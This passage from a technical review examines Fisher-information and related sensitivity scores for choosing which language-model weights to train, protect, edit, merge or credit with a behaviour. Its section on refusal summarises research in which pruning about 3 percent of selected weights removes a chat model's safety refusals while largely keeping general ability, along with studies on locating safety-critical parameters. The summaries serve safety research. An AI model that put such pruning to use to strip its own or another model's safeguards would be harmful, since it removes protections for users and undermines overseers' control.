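Every mask also needs the same measurements: the KL divergence from the intact model on ordinary text, the loss on known answers, and accuracy on at least one task that requires long responses. Shrinking the selected weights by 1, 10, 50 and 100 percent would distinguish two ways a score can fail. If its predictions are wrong at 1 percent, the problem is in the score or its estimate. If they are right at 1 percent but wrong at 100, the score works as defined, but deletion is too large a change for it to predict.

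## Using the scores to choose what to train, protect, edit or merge

Fine-tuning, editing and merging usually change each weight much less than deletion does, so scores based on small changes are more likely to predict the effects. Researchers use the scores to decide which weights to train, which to hold in place, where to store a new fact, and which weights to keep when combining two models. But computing a score is worthwhile only if it works better than a method that needs less computation, such as picking weights at random or treating them all alike.

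### Why low Fisher information limits the training gradient

Zhang and colleagues bound a parameter's expected gradient by a quantity proportional to √Fᵢ. The proof is shortest in reinforcement learning, where the model writes a response y to a prompt x and receives a reward r. Let hᵢ be the gradient of the whole response's log-probability with respect to parameter i.

1. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the gradient of the expected reward is gᵢ = E[r hᵢ].
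2. For each prompt, hᵢ averages to zero over the model's own responses. Subtracting the prompt's average reward r̄ therefore changes nothing, and gᵢ = E[(r − r̄) hᵢ].
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |gᵢ| ≤ √E[(r − r̄)²] × √E[hᵢ²]. The last factor is √Fᵢ.

Suppose the three-parameter model earns a reward of 1 for class 1 and 0 otherwise. The reward factor is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49. The gradient for a is 0.24, equal to its bound, while the gradient for c is 0 even though its bound is 0.54. If the reward is for class 3 instead, c has a gradient of −0.3, close in magnitude to its bound of 0.33, and a has a gradient of −0.06. High Fisher information therefore means that some reward could produce a large gradient, but whether it does depends on the actual reward.

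The same proof works for supervised fine-tuning if we replace r − r̄ with ν/π − 1, where ν is the probability of a response in the training data and π is its probability under the model. If the data always contain the same answer, and its probability under the model is P, the mean square of ν/π − 1 is (1 − P)/P, which is the odds against the answer. The upper limit on FI is therefore a special case of the bound.

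The bound is of little use for long texts that the model would not have written itself. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, its total probability is about 10⁻³⁰ and the signal factor is about 10¹⁵. Zhang and colleagues therefore focus on training with the model's own responses.

Even there, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small change in the weight. The bound applies to the expected gradient at one step, and Adam divides each step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that gradient noise and the optimiser also affect how far the weights move.

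### Training only the weights with high Fisher information

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the largest gradients fall on weights with high Fisher information. They scored every weight of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 800 maths problems, then estimated the reinforcement-learning gradient from eight responses to each of 300 other problems. The top 1 percent of weights by Fisher information contained 47.4 percent of the top 1 percent by absolute gradient, compared with the 1 percent expected by chance.

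Sampling noise could produce much of this overlap. Even if a weight's expected gradient is zero, an estimate from 2,400 responses will not be, and its typical size is roughly proportional to √Fᵢ. Weights with high Fisher information would then fill the top of the gradient ranking. Estimating the gradient separately on two halves of the problems would show how much of the ranking is stable. The overlap still matters for training because each update used only 32 responses and was even noisier.

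Their training experiment is more convincing. They chose the weights with the highest Fisher information before training, froze the rest, and ran 1,000 updates. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, was 22.7 percent before training and 56.4 percent after training every weight. The table gives the average accuracy over four runs when only some weights were trained.

| Share of weights trained | Highest Fisher information (%) | Random (%) | Share of the full gain with Fisher selection |
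|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7 | 23.2 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 51.4 | 23.9 | 85% |
| 0.5% | 54.0 | 26.4 | 93% |
| 1% | 55.0 | 31.1 | 96% |
| 5% | 56.0 | 47.6 | 99% |

A set of weights chosen once can keep working because the ranking changes slowly. When all the weights were trained, 71 to 78 percent of the highest-scoring set still ranked in the top set at later checkpoints, depending on the cut-off and the number of steps. In measurements made before training, the top 0.05 percent of weights accounted for about 80 percent of the total Fisher information.

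Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with distillation, in which a model learns from the probabilities a larger model assigns to its responses. When they trained only the 0.5 percent of weights chosen by Fisher score, the model solved 52.5 percent of 30 contest problems at least once in eight attempts. It solved 32.1 percent when the same share of weights was chosen at random and 47.5 percent when all weights were trained. Fisher selection therefore led random selection by about six problems, but its lead over full training was only one or two problems, which is too small to mean much.

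Random selection was the only alternative they tried. Choosing weights by size, or by the gradient on a few batches, would require less computation and might do as well.

### Random subsets can also be enough

The poor results for random weights seem to conflict with another experiment from the same year. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) also used reinforcement learning, to train random subsets of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were school maths, harder maths problems, and sorting names alphabetically. They drew 20 subsets, each with 1 percent of the weights. The subsets had almost no weights in common, yet training nearly any one of them worked at least as well as training all the weights.

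Training a random subset of the weights roughly matched full training down to 0.05 percent of the weights, but performance fell sharply at 0.01 percent. Training a random 1 percent did better than training only the first or only the last layer.

The likeliest explanation for the conflict is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Zhang and colleagues used the same rate, 0.0000005, for every subset. Adewuyi and colleagues searched for the best rate at each size:

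| Share of weights trained | Learning rate | Multiple of the full-training rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 and 0.004 | 1,000 and 4,000 |

Adam's behaviour explains these multiples well. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. To first order, one update therefore reduces the loss by the learning rate times the sum of the absolute gradients of the trained weights. A random 1 percent of the weights has about 1 percent of the sum over all weights, so it needs a learning rate 100 times higher to learn equally fast. Weights with high Fisher information have a much larger share of the sum and can learn at the ordinary rate.

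On this account, both results are right. Fisher information identifies a small set of weights that learns quickly without a change to the learning rate, but the model can learn the task without those particular weights. Adewuyi and colleagues saw training collapse more often with random subsets, though. The two groups used different models, batch sizes and numbers of updates, so the learning rate may not fully explain the different results. Tuning the rate separately for random and Fisher-selected weights in the same model would test this directly.

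Adewuyi and colleagues' theory is weaker than their experiment. They argue that only a few directions in parameter space matter for the output, and that any random subset of weights can cover them if it has more weights than there are directions. From 150 gradients they estimate about 44 such directions in the smaller model. But performance already falls sharply at 0.01 percent of the weights, which is 49,000 and far more than 44, so the number of directions does not explain the threshold.

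They also assume that no single weight contributes much to any important direction. If so, every weight's Fisher information would be within a moderate multiple of the mean. But in the model that Zhang and colleagues measured, the top 0.05 percent of weights average about 1,600 times the mean.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Training on a new task can destroy what a model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017 to prevent this. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

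L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θ* is the vector of weights after the old task, Fᵢ is the Fisher information for weight i on the old task's data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since ½δᵀFδ approximates the KL divergence, the penalty estimates how much the model's predictions on old inputs have changed, but it ignores interactions between weights.

*Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* gives a Bayesian derivation of the penalty. The posterior from the old data becomes the prior for the new task, so training should minimise L_new(θ) − log p(θ | old data). Near the old minimum, the first-order term of the logarithm vanishes, leaving a quadratic term. Replacing its second derivatives with the Fisher diagonal and absorbing the number of old examples into λ gives the penalty.

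Suppose the new task's loss is ½(x − 1)², where x is the change in a parameter. Without a penalty, the parameter would move by 1. With the penalty, it moves by 1/(1 + λF). For λ = 10, a moves by 0.29 and c by 0.08. Measuring a in the units of b would not change the outcome.

Dropping Fᵢ and penalising all changes equally takes less compute. *Where to Adapt Matters* tests both penalties on four language models fine-tuned for maths with LoRA, and uses commonsense questions to measure forgetting. The table averages the results over the four models.

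| Method | Maths accuracy (%) | Commonsense accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 59.2 | 33.0 |
| LoRA, equal penalty | 57.5 | 38.2 |
| LoRA, Fisher penalty | 58.7 | 36.8 |
| LoRA in selected layers only | 60.0 | 42.7 |

The equal penalty preserved more commonsense accuracy on three of the four models, while models trained with the Fisher penalty learned slightly more maths on average. Most of the maths difference comes from the smallest model. When the same models learned to write code, the two penalties did about equally well. These results give little reason to compute Fisher information for this purpose, although a different λ for either penalty could change the comparison.

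Some of the commonsense scores are hard to interpret because the test probably measures, in part, whether the model answers in the expected format. Llama-3-8B scored 32 percent before fine-tuning, close to chance, and 62 percent after ordinary LoRA training on code.

### Choosing layers for the new task

LS-LoRA, in the last row of the table, selects layers instead of using a penalty. It trains only the layers that change the direction of their input most, as measured by the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. It uses Fisher information only to justify this choice. Layers with low similarity tend to have a high average empirical Fisher on the new task, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91 across models and tasks.

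A theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on a layer's empirical Fisher that rises as the similarity falls. But the bound also contains a factor that differs between layers, so it doesn't guarantee that the two rankings agree, and the evidence that they do is the measured correlation.

On all four models, training the layers LS-LoRA selected worked better than training the same number of random layers. On Llama-3.2-1B, the selected layers gave 52.2 percent in maths and 31.8 percent on commonsense questions, compared with 51.4 and 27.1 percent for random layers. None of these comparisons used Fisher information to select layers, so the results support LS-LoRA's measure, which needs only a forward pass. Computing that measure on 100 prompts took 2.8 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters.

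### Training the weights that matter for the new task

EWC holds the weights with high Fisher information in place. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* recommends almost the opposite with its method, PIECE, which trains only the 0.1 percent of weights with the highest scores and freezes the rest. EWC computes its scores on old data and PIECE on new data, so the two policies conflict only if the same weights are important for both. The weights PIECE selected overlapped little between the new tasks, but this doesn't show whether they overlap with the weights that support the model's original abilities.

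One version of PIECE ranks weights by the empirical Fisher. Another uses

Sᵢ = |average of gᵢ| / √(average of gᵢ² + ξ)

where gᵢ is the gradient on one training example and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without ξ, this score is 1 for a weight whose gradient is 0.1 on every example and 0 for a weight whose gradient is 0.4 on half of them and −0.4 on the other half. It therefore measures how consistently the examples push a weight in the same direction. Like FI, it ignores how strong the push is.

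The main experiment trained models on eight tasks in sequence, in three different orders, and then used HumanEval to test whether they had kept their original programming ability. The table averages the Llama3-8B results over the three orders.

| Method | Average score on the eight tasks | Programming problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training all weights | 29.7 | 0.2 |
| EWC | 34.7 | 0.8 |
| LoRA | 40.8 | 28.7 |
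| Normalisation layers only | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| PIECE, empirical Fisher | 41.5 | 30.7 |
| PIECE, consistency score | 46.5 | 34.2 |

Ranking by the empirical Fisher was only slightly better than LoRA, which needs no scores. The consistency score was clearly better on both measures. EWC preserved almost no programming ability, which the paper attributes to the lack of the original training data. EWC's penalty can protect only what the old data cover.

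The results differ for Qwen3-14B, which had one pass through the data per task instead of five. It solved 59.8 percent of the programming problems after training all its weights, but only 50.8 percent after training with the version of PIECE that uses the empirical Fisher, so training fewer weights does not always protect old abilities better.

The main results don't include a comparison with training a random 0.1 percent of the weights. That comparison matters because training so few weights may limit forgetting regardless of which ones are chosen. Training a larger share of Llama3-8B's weights caused more forgetting, which suggests that the number of trained weights accounts for at least part of the protection.

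### Editing facts with a Fisher-weighted update

To edit facts, *FisherEdit* changes the down-projection matrix W in five layers. For each fact, it finds W's input vector k when the model processes the subject, and the output v that would make the model give the new answer. It then looks for a change Δ such that (W + Δ)k is close to v.

Many different changes achieve this, so the method chooses the one that minimises

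‖ΔK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔK_p‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²

The columns of K₁ are the input vectors for the new facts, and E contains the required changes in output. K_p contains the input vectors from previous edits, whose outputs should stay the same. The last term is the EWC penalty, with the empirical Fisher computed on 1,000 exam questions.

The expression is quadratic, so it has an exact solution without gradient descent. Each row δᵢ of Δ can be computed separately:

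δᵢ = eᵢK₁ᵀ (K₁K₁ᵀ + K_pK_pᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹

Here eᵢ is row i of E, and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of that row's Fisher scores. Because there are far fewer edits than inputs to the matrix, a standard identity reduces the inverse to that of a smaller matrix with one row and column per edit.

For example, if a row has two weights that both receive an input of 1, and the output has to rise by 1, an equal penalty raises each weight by 0.5. If the penalty is instead weighted by Fisher scores of 1 and 9, and λ is very small, the weights rise by 0.9 and 0.1. The sum of Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ² falls from 2.5 to 0.9, so the same change in output should disturb the model's other answers less.

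*FisherEdit* compares this method with AlphaEdit, which removes the part of each update that points along directions used by other knowledge. The table gives the average of three scores after 975 edits: whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether its answers about related facts stay the same.

| Model | FisherEdit | AlphaEdit, default penalty | AlphaEdit, best penalty tried |
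|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.8 | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84.1 | 82.7 | 83.1 |

Tuning AlphaEdit's penalty reduces the lead on Llama-3-8B to 0.3 points, but leads of 1.9 and 1.0 points remain on the other models. For Llama-3-8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000, so the edits did little damage to general language ability.

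The low-compute baseline, which penalizes all changes equally, averaged about a point less than *FisherEdit* on Llama-3-8B. The gap comes from related facts, where the baseline scored 72.2 and *FisherEdit* scored 75.7. Replacing only the top 1 percent of Fisher scores with the median lowered *FisherEdit*'s score to 74.0, so about half of its advantage on related facts depends on protecting a small group of weights.

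This is better evidence than a comparison with random choice, but the advantage may be smaller than it looks. The equal penalty used the same λ, without separate tuning. The order of the edits also matters. In three runs with shuffled edits, *FisherEdit* averaged 73.9 on related facts instead of 75.7, while AlphaEdit averaged 73.8. *FisherEdit* kept its lead in those runs because it did better on reworded questions.

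The paper also gives reasons to doubt that AlphaEdit's projection explains its results. The projection removes very few directions by default, and switching it off made little difference across most penalty strengths. But with a penalty of 0.001 on Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 88.5 and the equal penalty scored 87.7. These scores should be almost identical if the projection did nothing, so it may help more than the paper concludes.

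### Merging two models

Merging combines two models that started from the same base model, without any further training. The simplest method averages each weight. This can overwrite weights that one model depends on, so Dai and colleagues use FI to protect them:

1. Find the k percent of weights with the highest FI in each model.
2. Merge the models as usual.
3. If a weight is in the top group of only one model, restore that model's value.
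4. If it is in both groups or neither, keep the merged value.

They tried values of k from 1 to 10 percent and chose the one that performed best on separate validation questions. They applied the method to averaging and to task arithmetic, which multiplies both models' changes by a constant and adds them to the base model. A third method, TIES, discards part of each model's changes and then keeps the larger change wherever both remain. In TIES, protection can either exempt high-FI weights from the discarding or override the choice between the two changes.

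The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an accuracy of 0.616 on maths questions, and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, with 0.724 on health questions. The table gives each merged model's mean accuracy over the two subjects.

| Merging method | Without protection | With FI protection |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.524 | 0.533 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.587 | 0.586 |
| TIES, protection from discarding | 0.581 | 0.595 |
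| TIES, protection in the choice between changes | 0.581 | 0.584 |

The gains are at most 1.4 percentage points, and protection didn't help task arithmetic. Choosing a better merging method matters more, because averaging with protection is still 5 points behind task arithmetic without it. The results have no error bars. With 1,000 questions per subject, a mean accuracy near 0.58 would have a standard error of about 1 point. Comparing methods on the same questions reduces this noise, but some of the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

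Dai and colleagues also don't test protecting a random group of weights or a group chosen by another score. Restoring a few percent of the weights, however they are chosen, might help averaging, and the protected version has an extra setting, k, tuned on validation data. So for merging, protecting the weights chosen by FI has only been shown to work better than protecting none.

There is a theoretical reason to prefer a different score. The damage from merging depends on how far each weight moves and how strongly it affects the output, and FI measures neither. Fisher-weighted averaging, which Michael Matena and Colin Raffel proposed in 2021, accounts for both. It minimises the sum of the two models' EWC penalties, which gives

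θᵢ = (F_A,ᵢ θ_A,ᵢ + F_B,ᵢ θ_B,ᵢ) / (F_A,ᵢ + F_B,ᵢ)

If a weight is 1 in model A and 0 in model B, with Fisher information of 0.24 and 0.06 respectively, Fisher-weighted averaging gives a merged value of 0.8. Plain averaging gives 0.5, and FI protection gives 0.5, 1 or 0, depending on which top groups the weight belongs to. Fisher-weighted averaging would keep a weight like parameter c, which has high Fisher information and an FI of zero, close to its original value, but FI protection would not protect it.

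Dai and colleagues did not test Fisher-weighted averaging, so it can't be compared directly with FI protection. When Li, Dangel and colleagues merged eight language models, weighting by the empirical Fisher scored 5.1 points higher than equal weights, a baseline that takes little compute. FI protection added only 0.9 points to averaging, but the models and tasks were different.

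## Whether a sensitive parameter explains a behaviour

If a weight scores high on requests that a model should refuse, it is tempting to conclude that the weight implements refusal. But a high score only means that a small change to the weight would change the objective on those requests. Getting from "this parameter scores high on task T" to "this parameter implements T" takes four more premises:

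1. The score is specific to T, so the parameter doesn't score just as high on everything else.
2. No other parameters could do the same work.
3. The effect extends beyond very small changes to the trained model.
4. A single weight is the right unit for an explanation.

All four can fail. For example, deleting the super weight of Llama-7B halved the mean accuracy on seven tests. This is a good reason not to attribute any one of the seven abilities to that weight.

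### Weights that matter for refusal

The most thorough tests of specificity have been on safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models by the absolute value of weight times gradient, once on refusals and once on general instructions. Deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores removed the refusals, but in the smaller model it also lowered accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. A model has to process a request before it can refuse it, so weights that it needs for any text can also score high on refusals.

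Wei and colleagues then excluded every weight that also had a high general score. Deleting the remaining high-refusal weights, about 3 percent of the weights, still removed most refusals, while general accuracy stayed above 0.5. They tried many pairs of cut-offs, so the best result is somewhat optimistic, but it is good evidence that some weights matter more for refusal than for other tasks. However, freezing the weights with high refusal scores preserved refusal during later fine-tuning only when it used a handful of examples.

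Later findings conflict on how well such weights can be located. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) score each weight by multiplying the gradient of a safety rating by the standard deviation of the weights, which estimates how far a weight is likely to move. Adding noise to the top-scoring 1 percent weakened refusal far more than adding it to a random 1 percent, and also more than adding it to weights chosen by weight times gradient. The test tracked refusals, so it doesn't show whether the noise damaged other abilities. Qi and colleagues also report that training only the low-scoring weights almost fully preserved safety, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier freezing result.

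In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) checked whether different sets of harmful requests lead to the same weights being selected. They repeated each selection with ten datasets and divided the number of components selected all ten times by the number selected at least once. The ranges in the table cover several models and, for single weights, several cut-offs.

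| What is selected, and by which score | Overlap | Overlap without components important for general tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by weight × gradient | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weights, by weight size × input size | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons, by effect of removal on activations | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Added LoRA weights, by size | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't identify a stable safety region. That conclusion is a little too strong for the first row, because the overlap measure is very strict with ten selections. If all ten shared 80 percent of their weights and no two shared any others, the overlap would be 0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2) = 0.29. Ten random selections of 1 percent of the weights would have an overlap of practically zero.

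High overlap doesn't prove that there is a safety region either. Ranking weights by size alone would give a perfect overlap of 1 because it uses no data. The last column is more informative, as it shows that overlap falls in every row, so the selections agree most on components that general tasks also need.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five models. They then fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay along those directions. This preserved more of the new behaviour, useful or harmful, than keeping an equally large part along random directions. A model is apparently easy to change along these directions whatever the change is for, so its sensitivity to them doesn't show that they are specific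 to safety.

Tasks also share more of their mechanisms in some models than in others. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models using the same data and unlearning algorithms. It reports that, with all three algorithms, more disentangled models achieved a better balance between forgetting the target knowledge and retaining the rest.

### Randomisation tests for input maps

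Input maps have to meet an even more basic requirement, which is that they depend on what the network has learned. An edge detector can draw a convincing outline of a dog without using the network at all. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018):

- **Random parameters.** Replace the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively through the layers or in one layer at a time, and compute the map again.
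- **Random labels.** Train the same network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with the originals.

An attribution map that hardly changes when the network's weights change can't explain what the network learned. For the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients as they pass back through the network, among the methods that failed this test.

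Later experiments mostly support the plain gradient. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the maps from every method that left the gradients unmodified changed when the parameters were randomised. But the paper also suggests that random weights make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map may change for that reason alone.

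Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both passed. This is a better test because the correct answer is at least roughly known.

The original test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised a new image classifier layer by layer, found that its maps changed a lot, and took this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. But passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. A random-number generator seeded with the weights would also pass. So would a pixel map of FI in which every pixel's score equals the odds against the answer, because only rounding errors would determine the ranking, and new weights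 would change those errors.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If only certain weights could perform a task, changing those weights should also be the best way to change how the model performs it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's embedding, restores the original activations in a few layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then used the editing method ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time.

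The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact. The layer explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variance across all these conditions, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Causal tracing measures activations instead of gradients, so this is only indirect evidence about sensitivity scores.

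Successfully changing a behaviour by editing one location in a model shows that the location can control the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it for that behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model answer more truthfully by changing the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit, heads whose activations distinguished true from false answers worked much better than random heads. After they optimised the edit for each location, random heads often worked just as well, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own.

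Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that effective unlearning doesn't require changing one particular set of parameters. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that edits made with ROME and a related method work by diverting the model's attention so that it no longer retrieves the old fact, which stays in the weights.

If so, tests of the model's answers can't show whether a fact is gone. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by building models in which they knew where the facts were stored. They took the profiles of 1,200 invented people, including email addresses and phone numbers, from an existing dataset and divided the people into six groups. For each group, they picked a random 5 percent of the eligible weights and let the text about that group update only those weights. Then they tried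 to remove three of the groups with unlearning methods and checked which weights had changed.

For email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, the best existing method had an AUC of 0.515. The AUC is the probability that a weight from the correct set shows more sign of targeted change than a weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance. A simple method restricted to the correct weights reached 0.915, largely by construction. More importantly, further training recovered fewer of the addresses removed by the simple method than of those removed by the best existing one. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the two methods resisted recovery equally well.

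These results are consistent if a model can learn a new answer almost anywhere in its weights, but thoroughly removing the old one requires finding where it is stored. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that choosing components by their mechanism makes edits and unlearning more robust. But the design of *LACUNA* is evidence against the second premise, because six different random sets of weights could each store the same kind of information, so that information did not require a particular set.

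### Backups and counterweights

Other components can also take over without any retraining. Suppose two components supply the correct answer with strengths u = 2 and v = 1.5, and the answer's logit is the larger of the two. Deleting only the first component lowers the logit by 0.5, and deleting only the second leaves it unchanged. The gradient with respect to v is also zero, as it would be for a component the network never uses. But if the first component has already been deleted, deleting the second lowers the logit by 1.5.

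In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this can cause any score based only on a component's activation, its derivative and the effect of deleting it alone to fail. They also measure the effect in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and John gave someone a drink, three heads help the model name Mary as the recipient. Mary's logit is normally 2.57 higher than John's. Deleting all three heads reduces that difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate.

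To find the backups, Gong and colleagues used the Fisher matrix for the logits to measure the effect of deleting each remaining head, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads deleted. They ranked the heads by how much the effect increased. This ranking identified the backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. When they instead deleted other sets of three heads that did similar damage, as a control, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so damage alone does not explain the result.

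Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on after a deletion. They studied four chat models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these neurons gradually and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. The contributions followed a straight line:

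E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52. A component with a negative slope contributes more as the main signal weakens. The lines also predicted contributions at values of λ not used in the fit, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

The formula also shows how a counterweight can look dormant. If "own" is 2 and γ is −2, the component contributes 0 in the intact model, 2 when the signal is gone and 4 when it is reversed. A first-order score for that component alone would miss it, but a mixed second derivative, which measures how the component's effect depends on the main neurons, would detect it. Neither would detect a true switch, like the larger-of-two example.

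*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also describes a gradual response. As the researchers removed ten heads from a Pythia model one at a time, the backup heads contributed more, while other heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less.

### Larger changes and later training

The straight lines support the third premise. As long as the main neurons stayed within the range of values they take on ordinary inputs, measurements at a few points predicted the response to other large changes. Beyond full reversal, the response levelled off. First-order scores leave out these interactions, and the zeroing experiments show that an estimate based on small changes can be badly wrong about the effect of a deletion.

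Fine-tuning is another large change. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly measured which connections between weight matrices mattered for a task while they fine-tuned two language models. The important connections moved substantially, especially in the attention layers, even for a task that the model already did well. They therefore argue that a map of these connections made before training is a poor guide to which components to train. The weights with the highest Fisher information were more stable in Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, but a weight can stay sensitive while its role changes.

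### Single weights as units

A weight's effect depends on the earlier layers that produce the input it multiplies and on the later layers that use the result. A neuron is often a more natural unit than a single weight, because all its incoming weights together determine when it becomes active. The coordinates of the residual stream are partly arbitrary under rotation, so a single weight that reads from the stream may have no separate meaning.

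Larger units don't solve the other problems, though. In the overlap experiment, neurons overlapped less across datasets than single weights did once the general-purpose components were removed. In the truthfulness experiment, several attention heads could each control the behaviour. The best unit is probably whichever best predicts the effects of new interventions, and this may differ between tasks.

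### Using scores to choose causal experiments

Sensitivity scores are still a practical place to start, because one backward pass covers every parameter. The conditional method of Gong and colleagues needs two extra forward passes per candidate for each batch of text. That is easy for 141 heads, but for 1.7 billion weights, at a tenth of a second per pass, a single batch would take about 11 years. Scores can narrow the candidates to a number small enough to test experimentally.

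A shortlist can contain many false positives and still be useful, because experiments will eliminate them. Missing weights are a bigger problem, since nobody will test them. One remedy is to delete the shortlisted components and compute the scores again. In GPT-2 small, comparing gradient-based scores before and after deleting the three main heads identified the backup heads with an AUC of 0.938, almost as good as deleting every head in turn. However, this method requires knowing the main heads first.

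A claim that certain weights implement a task needs a control for each premise:

| Premise | Control | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the task | Select weights on one dataset, then test other datasets and unrelated tasks | Deletion damages unrelated tasks just as much |
| No substitutes | Optimise the same edit at random locations, and score again after deletion | Random locations work equally well, or backups take over |
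| Holds for larger changes | Change the weights in steps up to deletion, and repeat after fine-tuning | Predictions hold only for tiny steps or only for the original model |
| Single weights are the right unit | Compare with whole neurons, heads and directions | A larger unit predicts new interventions better |

It also helps to test whether the selected weights are sufficient for the behaviour. If the model learned the task through fine-tuning, one can copy only those weights from the fine-tuned model into the original and see whether the ability appears. As a control, one can copy the same number of randomly chosen weights that fine-tuning changed by similar amounts.

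These scores could be tested on the models from *LACUNA*, where the weights that store details about invented people are known. One could compute the gradient, weight times gradient, Fisher information and FI on questions about one group of these people, then check whether the weights that store their details rank highest. A score that failed this test would be a poor guide to where a model stores facts, even if deleting the weights it ranked highest did a lot of damage.
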